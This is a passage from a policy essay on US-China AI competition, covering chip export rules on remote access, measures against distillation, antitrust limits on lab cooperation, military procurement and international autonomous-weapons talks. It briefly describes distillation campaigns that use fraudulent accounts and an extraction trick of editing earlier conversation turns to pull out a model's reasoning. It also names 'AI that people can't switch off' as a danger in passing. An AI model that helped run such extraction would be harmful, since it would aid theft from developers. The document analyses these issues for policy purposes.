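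Chinese companies could also rent chips they couldn't buy. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of advanced American chips, and National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that much of this computing power served customers in China. A new rule, in force since 19 November, aims to stop that. Its main provisions, set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and by Holland & Knight, are:

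- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries.
- They also need a licence for any shipment of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies, and to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved buyers.
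- Stricter rules apply to factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers.

"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If training uses 40% of the chips' maximum speed, a data centre just below the limit could train Llama 13B, the model behind ChatBIT, from scratch in about three days. It would need more than ten years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the 2023 executive order.

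The limit therefore makes it much harder to train a frontier model on rented chips but hardly affects a military laboratory that wants to adapt a free model. The PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s in 2025 wanted about 2% of the limit. Chip controls slow military AI indirectly, by delaying the Chinese models that the PLA would later download.

They also burden friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for the new "authorized" status, which will immediately disrupt their work unless they already have approval. Data centres in south-east Asia have to investigate who owns their customers. Exceptions for American-owned companies give those companies an advantage over local competitors, some of which might run defensive services for their own governments.

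Chip controls should stay effective longer than a restriction on one model, since a country needs years to build advanced chip factories. But they also give China more reason to build its own factories, and distillation lets its companies do more with the chips they have. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published in Khaleej Times, quotes a former Alibaba engineer who says distillation is attractive because companies can reuse the result of one expensive query. Reuters adds that distillation doesn't eliminate the need for computing power.

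Congress may tighten the controls further. A Senate amendment to the annual defence bill would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China, but the House's version had no such ban (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A separate House bill would give Congress 30 days to block individual export licences.

### Measures against distillation

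American measures against distillation in 2026 consisted mostly of warnings, threats and proposed laws. In April the Trump administration pledged to help companies coordinate against it. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that if distillation became theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List. In September the security agencies published their accusations against six Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list over distillation.

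One difficulty is that distillation itself is legal, and breaking a developer's terms of use isn't necessarily theft. Two bills try to make the law more useful:

- The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two members of the House introduced in October, would have the government's standards institute, NIST, define a "distillation attack" and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing one. NIST would have to start working with companies within 180 days, according to The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026).
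- The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still before Congress in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it and the government to put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, to buy time for making American models safe.

Entity List designations would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to buy American technology openly, but a company that already uses fraudulent accounts and resellers could keep using them. Sanctions also would not remove a model from circulation once thousands of people had downloaded it.

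Technical barriers are quicker to introduce. In October, as Zhou describes, Anthropic began to prevent users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique for extracting a model's reasoning. This restriction also affects customers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, and any such barrier will probably work only until someone finds a way around it.

The scale of the alleged campaigns explains why companies want to share what they know. The accounts that Anthropic linked to three Chinese companies made about 670 exchanges each on average, and a busy programmer might easily make as many. Linking the accounts reveals the pattern, but this is harder if they are spread across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Just Security reports that an American think tank has identified data worth sharing, including network origins, behaviour and scrambled copies of prompts, which companies can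 match without revealing the text.

### What does antitrust law prevent?

American developers argue that antitrust law stops them from cooperating. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

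AI companies can probably share warnings about fraudulent accounts lawfully, but agreeing to delay model releases is legally much riskier, because courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this rule to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their proposal, when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every company pauses work on similar models until safeguards are ready.

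| Arrangement | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing contract | The companies agree to pause if any model fails | High, because it restricts output directly |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with one auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help to defend it |
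| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

Even a lawful arrangement may worry a company's lawyers, because state governments and private companies, as well as federal agencies, can sue, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A company can still ask for an official opinion, but Just Security notes that getting one often takes months.

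Six large companies share some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust worries had made members wary of discussing how to detect distillation and had prevented any discussion of how to stop it. He also said distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

Companies have an interest in blaming antitrust law, rather than their own rivalry, for limited cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale. The Just Security article describes antitrust as a central obstacle, though it acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. It was written by people who helped develop the bill it supports, so it isn't neutral. Still, Meserole's testimony and the companies' repeated requests for guidance since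 at least 2024 suggest that the legal worry is genuine.

In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share certain information about cyber threats. On 23 July 2026 members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would similarly protect companies that share information about serious dangers from AI, such as distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction, or AI that people can't switch off. It would also let companies agree to delay a model because of such a danger, if they told the Justice Department first. A company that was sued would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and solely to address the danger.

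Felstead suggests other ways to reach a similar result. Congress could amend a law that protects joint research but currently excludes agreements to restrict output. The agencies could also publish new guidance, although this wouldn't stop private lawsuits.

The leading companies could use any such exemption to protect themselves from competition. A joint delay would raise the value of models they already sell, and a shared standard for "trusted" customers could exclude a competitor's clients. These risks are small when companies exchange data about fraudulent accounts and much larger when they agree on release dates, so Congress could reasonably be stricter about release-date agreements. Such agreements would also stop working once an open model caught up.

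None of this would clearly help companies that wanted to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. If three developers agreed not to sell a model for fully autonomous weapons, a court might treat the agreement as an unlawful boycott, and the bill's list of dangers doesn't obviously cover that case. They would face much less legal risk if the law imposed the limit on all of them.

### Military procurement

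A government could put the same conditions into every military contract for AI. If every contract banned fully autonomous attacks, for example, a supplier could not win business by allowing them. The ban should also apply to what the armed forces do, because otherwise officers could avoid it by downloading an open-weight model.

The same approach can improve security. Suppose two companies can each supply a model for $100 million, and protecting its weights properly against foreign spies would cost another $20 million. If only one pays for protection, it bids $120 million and loses. If the contract requires protection, both bid $120 million and neither is at a disadvantage for protecting its weights. The ministry pays the extra $20 million, which is fair, since the country gains from the protection. But expensive requirements can keep out small companies, so the ministry might pay for their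 security checks separately.

These conditions don't depend on a technological lead, so they can last as long as the rules that set them. A defence secretary can change department policy with one memo, as Hegseth did in 2026, whereas changing a statute takes an act of Congress. Outsiders would also need a way to check compliance, such as records that an inspector general could examine.

Procurement rules can slow the spread of military AI only in narrow ways. They can make theft harder, and allies who buy the same systems might adopt the same limits. But the rules don't bind the PLA or anyone else who has downloaded a model.

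### Paying for defence first

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed more generally that governments delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Governments can seldom stop a useful technology, but they can influence the order in which technologies arrive. A technology that reduces risk can make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it with something less dangerous. In cyber security, examples of each might be training that stops a model from writing exploits, software that repairs flaws automatically, and programming languages that rule out common mistakes.

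Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related case for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He wants to speed up protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation, and prefers tools that people can use without relying on a central authority. He worries about one company or government controlling AI as well as about dangerous people obtaining it, so trusted access run by officials fits poorly with his idea. In 2025 he also suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two in an emergency.

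Many tools are useful for both attack and defence, including programs that find flaws and guidance software for interceptors, so both ideas are hard to apply. Officials may also fund an offensive weapon and call it defensive. Checking what a defensive project spends its money on partly solves this, because attackers benefit from better ways to find flaws but gain almost nothing when hospitals install updates sooner or replace insecure routers.

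In the earlier example, a four-month head start protected no machines in time. Halving the time vendors take to fix a flaw raised the share protected to 55%, while a fifth month of exclusive access raised it to only 21%. With the faster fixes, the share would reach 80% if users also updated three-quarters of their unpatched machines each month instead of half. These numbers are illustrative. Unlike exclusive access, faster fixes remain useful after everyone has the model.

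Such spending reduces the harm when the other policies fail and doesn't restrict competition between developers, but it doesn't close any route by which military AI spreads. Its main drawback is the expense, most of which governments would have to cover. The AI Cyber Defense Act would create a forum to develop standards for defensive uses of AI, but voluntary standards wouldn't fund repairs to old software.

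### International limits

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

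About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. One opponent can therefore block an agreement in 2028 as well. In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN committee to negotiate an instrument. Supporters could try to write a treaty outside the convention, but without the main military powers it would bind few of the most important armies.

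These talks concern weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, and they barely address general-purpose commercial models. A language model that summarises intelligence for an officer who then approves a strike would probably be outside any agreement, and nothing proposed so far would stop a company from selling or publishing such a model.

Governments have also held summits on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The resulting documents are not binding, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the one from A Coruña. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate American declaration from 2023, under which armed forces should test their AI, train the people who use it and keep senior officials responsible. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a commercial chatbot that an army uses,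 but it covers only how armed forces use AI and does not limit who may obtain it.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement applies to commercial models too, though neither side can easily check what software the other's nuclear planners use.

The United States and China have discussed commercial models more directly in talks about distillation. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The two governments have also opened a wider dialogue on AI, which could at least help each understand what the other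 is building.

China has little reason to restrain its developers without getting something in return. Better access to chips is probably the concession it would value most, but Washington tightened chip controls in the same week that Trump and Xi expected to meet in Shenzhen.
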